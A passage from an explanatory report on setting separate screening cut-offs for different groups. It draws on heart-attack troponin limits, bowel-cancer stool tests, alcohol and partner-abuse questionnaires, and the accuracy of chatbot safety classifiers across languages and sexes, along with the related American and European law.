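They start from the costs of the two errors. If someone's risk is $r$, leaving them unflagged has an expected cost of $r$ times the cost of a miss, and flagging them has an expected cost of $1-r$ times the cost of a false alarm. A clinic should therefore flag people when

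$$r\ge\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}+\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 20% risk for both groups. To catch 59% of cases in B, as it does in A, the clinic would have to lower B's cut-off to 7.7%. It would then follow up a person in B with a 10% risk but not a person in A with the same risk. Per 1,000 people in B, it would find 17 more cases and cause 128 more false alarms. That is more than seven false alarms for each extra case, and the clinic considers at most four acceptable.

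Corbett-Davies and Goel attribute unequal error rates to differences in how risk is spread within each group, including among people far from the cut-off. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate a similar point with a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%. Over ten days it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are accurate. But someone who carries an umbrella only when the chance is above 50% will have it on every wet day in the first city and on none in the second.

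A single cut-off on risk can require different raw-score cut-offs for different groups. In the Broward County data, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single risk cut-off would require a higher score for women than for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a tool which ignores sex treats women unfairly. Similarly, a 20% risk corresponds to a raw score of 1.78 in A and 0.98 in C. In B, using the 20% risk cut-off raises the raw cut-off to 1.90, while equal sensitivity would lower it to 0.98.

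Defenders of equal sensitivity can reply that "risk" depends on the test as well as the person. Corbett-Davies and Goel define it as the chance of being a case given the information available. If a questionnaire has no questions about control, a man whose partner controls his life gets the average risk of all men who gave the same answers. That figure may be accurate, but it is low because the relevant question is missing. On this view, it is unfair to measure one group less well, and a shared cut-off leaves that group to bear the consequences. Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives fits this view.

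Corbett-Davies and Goel accept part of this reply. They point out that a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores by judging applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. Creditworthy people in poor areas would then be refused loans. A designer who left out useful information through inexperience could cause similar harm. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) also supports improving accuracy, because it proves that, on well-behaved data, higher accuracy within a group reduces infra-marginality for that group. Both sides can therefore agree that B needs a better test, though they disagree about what to do until it has one.

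For safety screening, the argument for one cut-off holds only if each kind of error does the same harm in every group. If missing an abused woman is worse on average, because more abused women are in danger of being killed, the formula for weighing errors gives women the lower cut-off. Equal sensitivity would instead require a lower cut-off for men if the screen misses more of them. The argument also holds only if the probabilities are accurate for real abuse. If men hide abuse from the reference standard as well as from the screen, calibrated scores will understate their risk.

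The case for requiring equal sensitivity assumes that missed cases are equally serious in both groups. Otherwise, the rule may lower one group's cut-off just to find milder cases. Its defenders must also show that the extra flags do that group more good than harm. This is easier to show in a clinic than in a court, because a flag in a clinic leads to an offer of help rather than a stricter penalty. Chouldechova notes that some risk tools for offenders are also used to direct help to them.

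The purpose of the score also matters. Roy and colleagues prioritize missed cases for tools used to decide which patients get extra support after leaving hospital. They prioritize calibration for predictions of death in hospital, where doctors and families use the probability itself. A partner-abuse screen is closer to the support tools, because a positive result leads to a conversation and few people see a probability.

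Content moderation is more complicated because the two kinds of error may harm different groups. In a clinic, a patient whose abuse is missed and a patient who is wrongly flagged may belong to the same group, so that group can weigh one error against the other. In moderation, missing an attack on women harms women, but wrongly removing a harmless post about women harms its writer, who may be a man. A single cut-off on risk can still minimise the total harm, but women may reasonably object if the total gives a writer's inconvenience too much weight.

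## Separate cut-offs in practice: medicine, unknown group membership and law

Hospitals and screening programmes use separate cut-offs for men and women when they test for heart attacks, bowel cancer and heavy drinking. Some have followed their patients for years, so they can check whether the extra people flagged by a lower cut-off benefit. Hospitals also know each patient's sex, while chatbot operators usually don't know the sex of their users.

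### A lower heart-attack limit for women

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors diagnose heart attacks partly by measuring it. Healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), which four heart societies published in August, therefore sets a separate limit for each sex, the level that only 1% of healthy people of that sex exceed. For one common test, the limits are 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men.

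The limits come from healthy people because, according to the definition, no reference standard for heart attacks is independent of troponin. Researchers therefore cannot measure sensitivity at each cut-off and pick the best one. Separate limits give healthy women and healthy men the same false-alarm rate, but the test may still catch a larger share of heart attacks in one sex than in the other. The 2018 version of the definition only recommended separate limits, but the new version makes them part of the diagnostic criteria, as Zaman, Makarious and colleagues (2026) point out in a commentary, *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*.

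The Scottish High-STEACS trial tested the change in ten hospitals between 2013 and 2016. The hospitals replaced an older troponin test, which had a single cut-off of 40 or 50, with a more sensitive test and the separate limits of 16 and 34. The trial randomly assigned hospitals to switch early or late. Laboratories ran both tests on all 48,282 patients, but doctors saw only the result of the test their hospital was using at the time.

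*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports that the new test found heart damage in 1,470 women and 301 men whom the old one would have missed. The number of women with detected damage rose by 42% and the number of men by 6%. The new test flagged 22% of women and 21% of men.

The lower limit accounts for about three fifths of the increase in women identified. Of the 1,470 women, 569 had levels above 26, the new test's limit when both sexes share one, so the better test would have found them without a separate cut-off. The lower limit for women added the other 901. Within a year, 13% of the 901 had a later heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, the same share as among the 569. Only 2% of women below the limit of 16 did, so the lower limit found women at real risk.

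Reviewers diagnosed a classic heart attack, the kind caused by a clot in a diseased artery, in 32% of the newly identified women, compared with 52% of the women whom the old test had also flagged. The rest of the newly identified women had heart damage from other causes, for which the usual treatments may not help.

Detecting more cases led to somewhat more treatment, but women were still treated less often than men. After the switch, the share of patients with heart damage who had an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) rose from 18% to 26% among women and from 38% to 46% among men, so the gap stayed at 20 percentage points. Differences in diagnosis do not fully explain the gap, because even among patients with a classic heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram after the switch. Doctors may have been reluctant to act on a mildly raised result, as some Veterans Health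 Administration clinicians seem to have been with men's answers about abuse.

Before the switch, 18% of women with heart damage had a later heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within one year. After the switch, the share was 17%, and a comparison that adjusted for other differences found no benefit for women.

The results looked better after five years. In *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*, Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023) followed the 1,771 patients whom only the new test had identified, 83% of them women. Of those who came to hospital before the switch, 63.0% had a heart attack or died of any cause, compared with 53.9% of those who came after it. After adjustment, the risk was 18% lower, with a confidence interval of 6% to 28%. Care may have improved over those years for other reasons, but the result held when the researchers analysed only the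 period when some hospitals had switched and others had not.

Among all patients with heart damage, outcomes improved most clearly in those whose damage did not come from a heart attack. Doctors who saw a raised result may have looked for other illnesses and treated them. Little of the benefit to women may therefore have come from better diagnosis of heart attacks, which was the purpose of the lower limit.

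High-STEACS also cannot separate the effect of the lower limit for women from that of the better test. Two later trials, *DANSPOT* in Denmark and CODE-MI in Canada, are designed to test separate limits directly. DANSPOT covers 22 of Denmark's 23 clinical centres. *Optimizing the Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction/Injury in Women*, from the BC Centre for Improved Cardiovascular Health, lists CODE-MI as active but no longer recruiting.

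The effect also depends on the test. *Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin*, a review, describes a study of 2,734 patients tested for a different form of troponin. Separate limits changed the diagnosis for three of them. Two women were newly diagnosed with a heart attack, and one man no longer was. The *Fifth Universal Definition* predicts a larger effect with the latest version of that test, for which the women's limit is half the men's.

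Troponin levels also rise with age, and according to the definition, this difference is as important as the one between the sexes. But no manufacturer has sought approval for age-specific limits, and most studies of healthy people include too few young and old participants to set them.

### Stool tests in Stockholm and Gotland

The Swedish region of Stockholm–Gotland invites everyone aged 60 to 69 to take a home test for blood in the stool every two years. Since 2015, the cut-off has been 40 micrograms per gram for women and 80 for men. A woman with a result of 60 is offered a colonoscopy, but a man with the same result is not.

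Programmes with a single cut-off had missed a larger share of cancers in women. In *Interval cancer after two rounds of a Swedish population-based screening program*, Ribbing Wilén and Blom (2023) looked at people diagnosed with bowel cancer within a year of their test. The median test result was 153 in women and 265 in men. Women more often had tumours in the first part of the colon, where tumours gave lower results in both sexes. The difference in results between women and men was clear for early cancers, which screening is meant to find, and absent for advanced ones.

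Over two rounds of screening, the test caught 68% of cancers in women and 64% in men, a difference that could be due to chance. Ribbing Wilén and Blom estimate that with a cut-off of 80 for everyone, sensitivity would have been significantly lower in women. They counted missed cancers by checking a national register for two years after each invitation, so they could find misses even if nobody had reviewed the negative result. Some of those cancers may have started growing after the test.

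The lower cut-off for women means more colonoscopies for each cancer found. The published counts add up to 4,169 women and 3,644 men who tested positive. Screening found cancer in 204 of these women and 246 of these men, or about one cancer for every 20 positive tests in women and every 15 in men. The difference is partly because bowel cancer is less common in women.

By another measure, the programme serves men less well. Among people whose screening found no cancer, 6.7 per 10,000 women and 10.9 per 10,000 men were diagnosed before the next round. A cut-off of 80 for both sexes would have made these rates similar by missing more cancers in women. But bowel cancer is more common in men to begin with. In each sex, the rate of cancers diagnosed between rounds was roughly a third of that sex's rate before screening began.

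Someone who favours a single cut-off on risk, as Corbett-Davies and Goel do, might lower the men's limit instead if a man who scores 80 is more likely to have cancer than a woman who scores 40. Cancer is more common among men who test positive than among women who do, but those rates are averages over everyone who tested positive and don't show the risk at each limit.

In this programme, detecting more cases led fairly directly to more help. The programme offers a colonoscopy to everyone who tests positive, and 87% of those who tested positive in the second round had one. In the Scottish hospitals, by contrast, each doctor decided whether to investigate further. The Swedish study did not measure deaths, so it cannot show how many lives the lower cut-off saved. Sweden now uses separate cut-offs throughout the country.

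### Two questionnaires with contested cut-offs

AUDIT-C is a three-question screen for risky drinking, scored from 0 to 12. The questions cover how often people drink, how much they drink on a typical day and how often they drink heavily. *Alcohol Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment (SBIRT)* (2020) gives a cut-off of 3 for women and 4 for men.

The reason for women's lower cut-off is biological. *Combining family history and alcohol screening measures to identify emerging adults* (2025) explains that the same amount of drinking gives women a higher concentration of alcohol in the blood, and that women develop alcohol-related diseases at lower levels of drinking. The lower cut-off reflects this greater danger, not an assumption that women understate how much they drink.

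In *AUDIT, AUDIT-C, and AUDIT-3*, a study in Namibia, a cut-off of 3 on a three-question alcohol screen caught 99.3% of high-risk drinkers among men and 91.7% among women, with false-alarm rates of 22% and 23%. The usual pair of cut-offs, 4 for men and 3 for women, would lower men's sensitivity to 91.5%, almost the same as women's. This would equalize sensitivity only by missing more men, though it would also halve men's false alarms. All these sensitivities are probably too high, because the reference standard was the full ten-question AUDIT, which includes the same three questions.

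*Screening student drinking behaviors* (2024) compared AUDIT-C with a diagnostic interview in Norwegian students. The best cut-offs were 6 for men and 5 for women, which flagged 40% of each sex. Only 10.5% of the men and 7.2% of the women had an alcohol use disorder, so precision (the share of flagged students who had the disorder) was 22% for men and 15% for women. These figures imply that the screen caught about five in six cases in both sexes. For the full AUDIT, the best cut-offs were 9 for men and 10 for women, so which sex had the lower cut-off depended on the version used.

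The Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale has ten questions and a maximum score of 30. Its developers designed it for mothers, with an original cut-off of 10. *The Impact of the New Families Home Visiting Program on Depressive Symptoms* (2024) reports that researchers have recommended cut-offs from 5 to 13 for fathers, most often 10. In *Depression in fathers in the postnatal period*, Edmondson, Psychogiou and colleagues (2010) interviewed 192 British fathers and found that a score above 10 worked best. *Paternal postnatal depression in Japan* reports a cut-off of 8 for fathers, compared with 9 for Japanese mothers.

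Some of this disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things as a case. *Assessing the Mental Health of Fathers, Other Co-parents, and Partners* (2021), a review, cites one study that recommends a cut-off of 10 for depression and 6 for any distress, including anxiety. A clinic that chose 6 for fathers and kept 10 for mothers would be looking for milder problems in fathers, not correcting for the way men answer. The review sets aside the highest recommendation, 13, because it came from an older version of the scale with 13 questions.

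These studies of AUDIT-C and the Edinburgh scale measured accuracy, not whether the people flagged drank less or recovered sooner. Anyone justifying a separate cut-off for detecting abused men would have to say which medical precedent applies. Men might score lower than women who experienced the same abuse, as women with bowel cancer score lower than men on the stool test. Or the same score might indicate a different degree of danger in men and women, as with AUDIT-C.

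### When the operator has to guess the group

A chat platform can ask users which group they belong to, detect the group from the message, or infer it from indirect signs.

Asking users their age or sex is the simplest method, and it works if they answer truthfully. It tends to fail when they have a reason to lie, as teenagers do if adults get fewer restrictions. A man who is hiding abuse may dislike being asked about himself before he has said anything. Many people use chatbots without giving their sex.

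Software can detect a message's language from the text itself, but it can still make mistakes with very short messages, mixed languages or Hindi written in Latin letters. An operator should therefore test the software on the kind of text that the safety classifier handles worst. Dialect is harder to detect, because a few features of African American English in a message do not prove who wrote it, and many speakers switch to standard English when they type.

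Sex and age usually have to be inferred, and wrong guesses undo part of what a separate cut-off gains. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group C from the earlier worked example, where lowering C's cut-off from 1.0 to 0.2 raised its sensitivity from 58% to 84%. But suppose the platform has to guess, recognises only 80% of the users in C and wrongly places 10% of the users in A in C:

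| Change from a shared cut-off of 1.0 | All users placed correctly | With wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cases caught in C | 13 | 10 |
| Extra false alarms in C | 117 | 93 |
| Extra cases caught in A | 0 | 6 |
| Extra false alarms in A | 0 | 224 |

Group C keeps four fifths of its gain, with a sensitivity of 79% instead of 84%. The wrong guesses do more harm to A. Because A is nine times as big, its 900 users misplaced in C outnumber the 800 users in C whom the platform recognised. False alarms for each extra case detected rise from 9 to 20. A method that guesses correctly for 89% of users, as this one does, can still apply a small group's cut-off mostly to people outside that group.

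The example assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the scores, which may not be true in practice. Suppose a classifier misses some men's distress because they write about it tersely, and the platform guesses sex from writing style. If terse writing also makes them easier to identify as men, the platform will recognise many of the men who need the lower cut-off, and C will lose less than the table shows. If terse messages give too few clues to guess from, those men will be left with the higher cut-off. An operator can find out which happens only by testing the classifier and the guessing method together on users whose sex it knows.

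### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already infers group membership on a large scale. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes the inputs as behavioural and account-level signals. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* lists usage patterns, account age, usual times of activity and the user's stated age. Users who state at sign-up that they are under 18 get extra protections automatically, so the system uses both declared and inferred membership.

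TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls* reports that an account the model places under 18 gets tighter limits on graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. This changes the rules for the account rather than lowering the cut-off on a safety classifier, but it depends on the same kind of guess about group membership, and the age model makes the same two kinds of error.

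Wrongly restricted adults are easier to discover than missed teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a prediction can change over time and move an adult's account into the teenage version. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and verification removes the restrictions. A 16-year-old whom the model takes for an adult gets no such prompt and has little reason to complain. OpenAI can therefore use appeals to count the adults the model wrongly restricts, but to estimate how many teenagers it misses, OpenAI would have to check a random sample of the accounts it judged to be adult.

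Verification also reduces adults' privacy, since they prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie-based check. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that when OpenAI first announced the plan, it called the system "a privacy compromise for adults" that it considered worthwhile.

If a platform guessed users' sex to choose a cut-off for partner abuse, its mistakes would be harder to correct than mistakes about age. An adult wrongly given the teenage version notices that some content is unavailable. But a man whom the platform took for a woman would see nothing unusual if the classifier failed to flag his message, because he would not know that a different cut-off existed. A clinic can correct a wrong entry for sex while the patient is in the room.

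### What American and European law regulates

In the United States, employers may not "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests, adjust the scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), *The Public Health and Welfare*, 2011). The ban therefore also covers converting raw scores separately for men and women, as within-group calibration does.

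The ban, in a section titled *Unlawful employment practices*, covers tests used to select or refer people for jobs or promotion, not a clinic's questionnaire or a chatbot's safety classifier. An employer who chose applicants by their AUDIT-C scores could not use cut-offs of 3 for women and 4 for men, but a doctor can use them with the same people. The list of protected groups does not include age or language, although a cut-off based on language might raise questions about national origin. Other discrimination laws may still apply to clinics and platforms.

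The European Union's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, widened this permission, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the strict conditions that the new Article 4a still places on providers of high-risk systems. Providers may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict its re-use, protect it with state-of-the-art security and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

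The article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, all of these groups may use sensitive data in exceptional cases. The bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A guard model that misses suicidal messages from one ethnic group could plausibly qualify on health and safety grounds, even if the law does not class it as high-risk.

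European data-protection authorities had reservations about the wider permission when the Commission proposed it. They supported making the Act easier to apply but warned against lowering the protection of personal data, according to Mondaq. The same amendments delayed the deadlines for the rules on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

In European law, sensitive data includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or language. A company comparing a classifier's miss rates for men and women therefore doesn't need Article 4a to record users' sex. It may need Article 4a for their messages, however, because a user who describes injuries or suicidal thoughts discloses health information. Guessing ethnicity from dialect may also create sensitive data that the user never provided.

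### Open questions for chat safety systems

Article 4a permits companies to use sensitive data to correct bias, but it is unclear whether a permanent separate cut-off counts as correction. A company can audit its classifier using group labels for a sample of users and delete them afterwards, but to apply a separate cut-off by ethnicity, it needs every user's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. That is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is gone. A company could avoid the problem by using the data to retrain the classifier and then applying one cut-off to everyone.

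Neither the American ban nor Article 4a settles whether a chat platform may flag men's messages about abuse at a lower score than women's. Under general discrimination law, the answer might depend on what the flag does. If it adds a helpline number to the reply, the lower cut-off gives men more help, and women could object. If it blocks the conversation or alerts someone else, the lower cut-off burdens men. Many systems use the same flag for both purposes, so a platform might have to separate them before it could defend different cut-offs.

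Separate cut-offs by language face fewer obstacles. The operator doesn't have to build a profile of the user, and the cut-off applies to a message instead of a person. Someone who writes in both Bangla and English would get the cut-off that fits each message.

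## Improving the test instead of moving the cut-off

When a group's scores do little to distinguish cases from non-cases, as in group B of the worked example, a lower cut-off finds more cases only by causing many more false alarms. To do better, a clinic or platform has to make the test distinguish them more accurately in that group, by rewriting the questions, retraining the classifier or adding a second test. Researchers have proposed many such changes but have seldom measured how many missed cases these changes recover.

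### Questions written with the missed group

In *Towards the development of an intimate partner violence screening tool*, Stephenson, Hall and colleagues wrote a six-question screen for gay and bisexual men. They held focus groups, surveyed about 1,100 men, had 13 experts review a draft and tried it out in interviews with 47 gay and bisexual men. The screen covers monitoring, control and abuse related to HIV, which common screens leave out.

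In an online sample of 822 men, the new screen flagged 30.7% and a commonly used one flagged 7.5%. Stephenson and colleagues had no reference standard for which men were abused, so the higher rate could reflect more cases found, more false alarms or both. Suppose the new screen flagged everyone the old one did. If every man it flagged was abused, the old screen caught only about a quarter of those cases, but if only the men flagged by both were abused, about three quarters of the new screen's flags were false alarms.

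The choice of questions can raise the number of cases counted, as a longer scale by two of the same researchers illustrates. For *The IPV-GBM Scale*, Stephenson and Finneran (2013) asked 912 gay and bisexual men in Atlanta whether each of 30 acts would be violent if a male partner did it. For hitting, 96% said yes, compared with 47% for secretly reading text messages and 21% for criticising clothes. All three are in the scale because the statistical method groups acts that men tend to judge alike, even if most don't consider them violent. Criticism of clothes was also the most common act, experienced by 18.5% of the men in the past year. The same method dropped threats to reveal a man's sexual orientation, which half the men considered violent and which a screen written for heterosexual women is unlikely to cover.

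Clinic staff in western Sweden who had used the PVS complained that it was hard to understand and had no questions about psychological or sexual violence, which led to a new Swedish tool. *The questions on violence (FOV) tool for interpersonal violence inquiry* evaluates the new tool's content, its clarity and whether people answer the same way twice, but a tool can do well on all three and still miss many abused patients.

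The NorVold Abuse Questionnaire, which asks about violence over a lifetime, has better evidence behind it. *Lifetime prevalence of polyvictimization among older adults in Sweden* reports results from checking it against interviews in both sexes. For physical violence, the questionnaire caught 96% of cases in women and 76% in men, with false-alarm rates of 15% and 8%. If the answers behaved like normally distributed scores, relaxing the questions for men until their false-alarm rate also reached 15% would raise the share of cases caught in men to about 86%, and closing the remaining ten-point gap with women would require better questions.

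For emotional violence, the questionnaire caught 83% of cases in men and 75% in women, but among people who were not cases, it wrongly flagged 28% of men and 2% of women. Improving these questions for men would mean reducing false alarms.

### Asking about both partners, and about fear

Asking what each partner did to the other can reveal abuse that a patient leaves out when asked only about being hurt. The Dutch addiction-clinic screen found 11 of the 82 victims only through questions about the patient's own violence. In Kraanen and colleagues' study, adding those questions raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.85 at one site and from 0.80 to 0.84 at the other, but false-alarm rates also rose, from 6–8% to 16–19%. Much of the gain in sensitivity therefore looks like the effect of a lower cut-off, and the small gain in AUC could be due to chance.

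The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) has a ten-question screen of the same kind, which Portnoy, Relyea and colleagues (2023) describe in *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence Experience and Use*. The questions come in pairs, for example whether the patient screamed or cursed at a partner and whether the partner screamed or cursed at the patient. Each question includes specific examples of the behaviour, and one answer of "rarely" is enough for a positive result. Among 155 patients in mental-health care, 63 of 124 men and 13 of 31 women reported abuse by a partner in the past year. Of these 76 patients, 67 also reported behaving abusively themselves.

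Equal reporting by men and women would be encouraging if the patients had also taken a reference test, but they did not. Clinicians offered the screen to only 200 of 1,720 eligible patients, and most of the reported abuse was screaming or insults. Portnoy and colleagues call for research on the combined screen's accuracy. Earlier studies had tested its two halves separately among women veterans. One of these, *Accuracy and acceptability of a screening tool for identifying intimate partner violence* by Portnoy, Haskell and colleagues (2018), found the half about the patient's own behaviour promising.

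The Dutch screen starts with questions about the partner's behaviour, because its developers had noticed that patients talk about that more easily, whereas the VHA screen starts with the patient's own. Kraanen and colleagues suggest testing whether the order of the questions matters, and also adding an answer such as "sometimes", which may be easier to give than a plain yes.

*Validity of the ACTS intimate partner violence screen in antenatal care*, an Australian study of 1,067 pregnant patients, gives some support for that second idea. The patients reported whether a partner had made them afraid, controlled them, threatened them, or slapped or physically hurt them. When the answers were yes or no, 83 screened positive, compared with 133 when there were five options from "never" to "very frequently". The reference standard identified 108 cases, so the yes-or-no version caught at most 77%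 of them, and the five-option version gave at least 25 false alarms. Everyone answered the yes-or-no version first, so some of the difference may come from women changing their minds.

For men, a question about fear probably works better as a follow-up than as part of the screen. Only 14% of the abused men in the British cohort had felt scared of a partner, so a screen that required fear would miss most of them. If a man says yes to a question about specific acts, follow-up questions about fear, injury and self-defence can help a clinician distinguish an ordinary quarrel from dangerous abuse. These questions can improve precision, but they don't help identify abused men who answer no to every screening question.

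The table shows which of these questionnaires have a measured sensitivity. The last row is for the short questions that Heyman and colleagues tested in military surveys.

| Questionnaire | Sensitivity measured in these studies? | In whom |
|---|---|---|
| Six questions for gay and bisexual men | No | |
| 23-item scale for gay and bisexual men | No | |
| Swedish questions on violence | No | |
| VHA use-and-experience screen | Only its two halves | Women veterans |
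| Australian four-question screen | Yes | Pregnant women |
| Dutch addiction-clinic screen | Yes | Men and women together |
| NorVold Abuse Questionnaire | Yes | Men and women separately |
| US military questions | Yes | Men and women separately |

### Letting software score the answers

Some missed men have already given an answer that should count as positive. *Sex Differences in Intimate Partner Violence Lethality Risk Screening Administration and Outcomes* reports that VHA clinicians recorded nearly one in five such men as negative, so these men never got the questions about the risk of being killed. Because any yes counts as positive, software could apply the scoring rule.

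If a screen's questions caught 50% of abused men but clinicians recorded a fifth of those positive results as negative, only 40% of abused men would reach the follow-up questions. Automatic scoring would send the other 10% to the follow-up questions too, without changing the screen's questions or the cut-off. Clinicians could still overrule the software, but only after asking the follow-up questions and writing down a reason.

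### More training data from the group

For a classifier, the nearest equivalent to writing better questions is training on more examples from the group it serves badly. Du and colleagues tested this in 81 training runs on three base models, the general-purpose language models from which developers build decision models. Most runs used 24,000 training items. In one set of runs, they replaced some English items with Tamil ones. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate each model was in Tamil than in English.

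| Base model | No Tamil items | 2,000 Tamil items | 8,000 Tamil items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

In Qwen3.8, the first 2,000 Tamil items reduced the loss by 5.7 points, and another 6,000 reduced it by only 2 more. The Swahili loss also fell more at first, from 11.9 points to 9.2 and then to 8.7. Gemma 4 had little room to improve, and its changes are small enough to be noise.

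Changing the base model made more difference than adding any amount of Tamil data in these runs. Even before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 lost only 3.9 points in Tamil, while Qwen3.8 lost 21.4. But a weak base model may still be usable. Other developers have published two decision models built on Qwen3.5 that lose only 4.6 points on average, although they haven't disclosed their training data.

These losses are averages over many kinds of task. Du and colleagues compared four training mixes, and Qwen3.8's accuracy at recognising toxic Tamil text stayed between 50% and 55% with all of them. English examples of toxic text did not help, although English maths problems raised accuracy on Tamil maths from 56% to 84%. None of the mixes included labelled examples of toxic text in Tamil, so the most obvious repair for a safety classifier remains untested. Kim and colleagues' dialect experiment is more encouraging,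 because training on equal amounts of each dialect removed the difference in false alarms.

Extra training data can also make a model less accurate. Adding English examples of judging whether a passage answers a question lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on the same task in Tamil from 94% to 67%. An operator who adds training data should therefore retest the model in every language, including those in which it worked well before.

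*IndicGuard* (2026) tests a guard model for Indian languages, trained on several mixes of data, some with examples adapted to local culture. The model's accuracy on users' Hindi prompts was between 83.6% and 84.5% for four of these mixes. The tables also list "recall", which normally means sensitivity, but it equals accuracy in every row. That happens when researchers average the recall for safe and unsafe prompts, weighted by how common each is. The tables therefore don't show how many unsafe Hindi prompts the model missed.

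### Test items that hide the gap

A fix can also look better than it is when the questions used to evaluate it are too easy. Du and colleagues gave 25 decision models the same questions in two translations, one by people and one by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In Tamil reading comprehension, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the machine translation.

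This probably happens because a language model's translation stays close to the English wording. People who speak the language don't write that way, so the smaller loss may not apply to real messages.

The effect may have distorted the study's own safety results. Accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, even though Tamil did worse overall. People had translated the Swahili toxicity items, while a language model had translated the Tamil ones. An operator who trains and tests a classifier on text translated by a language model could see a gap disappear from the test results while real users still experience it.

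### Translating messages into English

An operator can translate each message into English before classifying it, instead of training the classifier in another language. Yao and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with 50,000 voice-assistant requests in 50 languages, using a small OpenAI model as the translator. The three commercial systems in the study handle a request automatically if their confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise pass it to a person.

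Before translation, among requests that a system interpreted correctly in both languages, it handled the English version automatically more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Translation reduced the gap to 0.8 to 1.4 points. On one system, it raised the share of Swahili requests handled automatically from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English.

Part of that improvement came from higher scores rather than better separation. When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own cut-off for a 5% error rate, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points after translation, compared with 17.3 to 18.9 before. On two of the systems, the error rate among the Swahili requests they handled also rose by one to two points.

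The test requests were translations from English, which might have made them easy to translate back. But translation also helped with requests that native speakers had written in five African languages. On those requests, the systems' accuracy rose from 70–84% on the originals to 89–92% on the English translations.

The same gain may not apply to hate speech or pleas for help. A classifier needs only the general meaning of a request to play music to recognise it, but an insult may depend on a slur, a tone or a local reference that a translator softens or removes, and the classifier would then miss the message. To find out how often this happens, an operator would need messages written by native speakers, with labels based on the original text.

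### Adding a definition to the instructions

An operator can also try to correct a narrow idea of harm by adding a definition, if the classifier follows written instructions. In the identity-swap study, adding a definition did not reliably reduce the excess misses for women. Wang and Song found that in 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses for women, the explanation still described the attack as personal.

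Because the definition omits immigration status, Hy4 also missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. An operator who tries this fix should name every group the policy protects and then retest the system on all of them.

### Two-stage screening

Two-stage screening uses a short first test with a low cut-off, and then gives everyone it flags a longer test or a human review. If the first stage catches a share $s_1$ of cases and flags a share $f_1$ of non-cases, and the second stage flags shares $s_2$ and $f_2$ of those who reach it, then

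$$\text{sensitivity}=s_1s_2,\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=f_1f_2$$

The second stage can only lower the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The method works because the low first cut-off sends most cases on to the second stage, where the better test removes most of the false alarms.

Take 1,000 people in group B, 50 of them cases, and suppose that the long test catches 95% of the cases it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the non-cases:

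| Arrangement in group B | Long tests given | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test alone, cut-off 1.0 | 0 | 29 | 151 |
| Short test alone, cut-off 0.2 | 0 | 42 | 400 |
| Cut-off 1.0, then long test | 180 | 28 | 8 |
| Cut-off 0.2, then long test | 442 | 40 | 20 |

With the low cut-off and the long test, the clinic finds 80% of the cases and wrongly flags only 2% of the non-cases. No cut-off on the short test alone comes close to that in group B.

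The main drawback is the extra testing time. Kraanen and colleagues put the full CTS2 questionnaire at 12 to 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per person, the lower first cut-off adds about 66 hours of testing and finds 12 more cases, or roughly five hours per extra case. If only B's cut-off is lower, people in B also bear more of the burden, because 400 of them who are not cases have to complete a long questionnaire about abuse.

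The clinic could instead use the low first cut-off for everyone. The two stages would then find 92% of cases in group A and 80% in group B. That is 8 points more in A and 22 points more in B than the short test alone finds at a cut-off of 1.0, so the gap would shrink from 26 points to 12.

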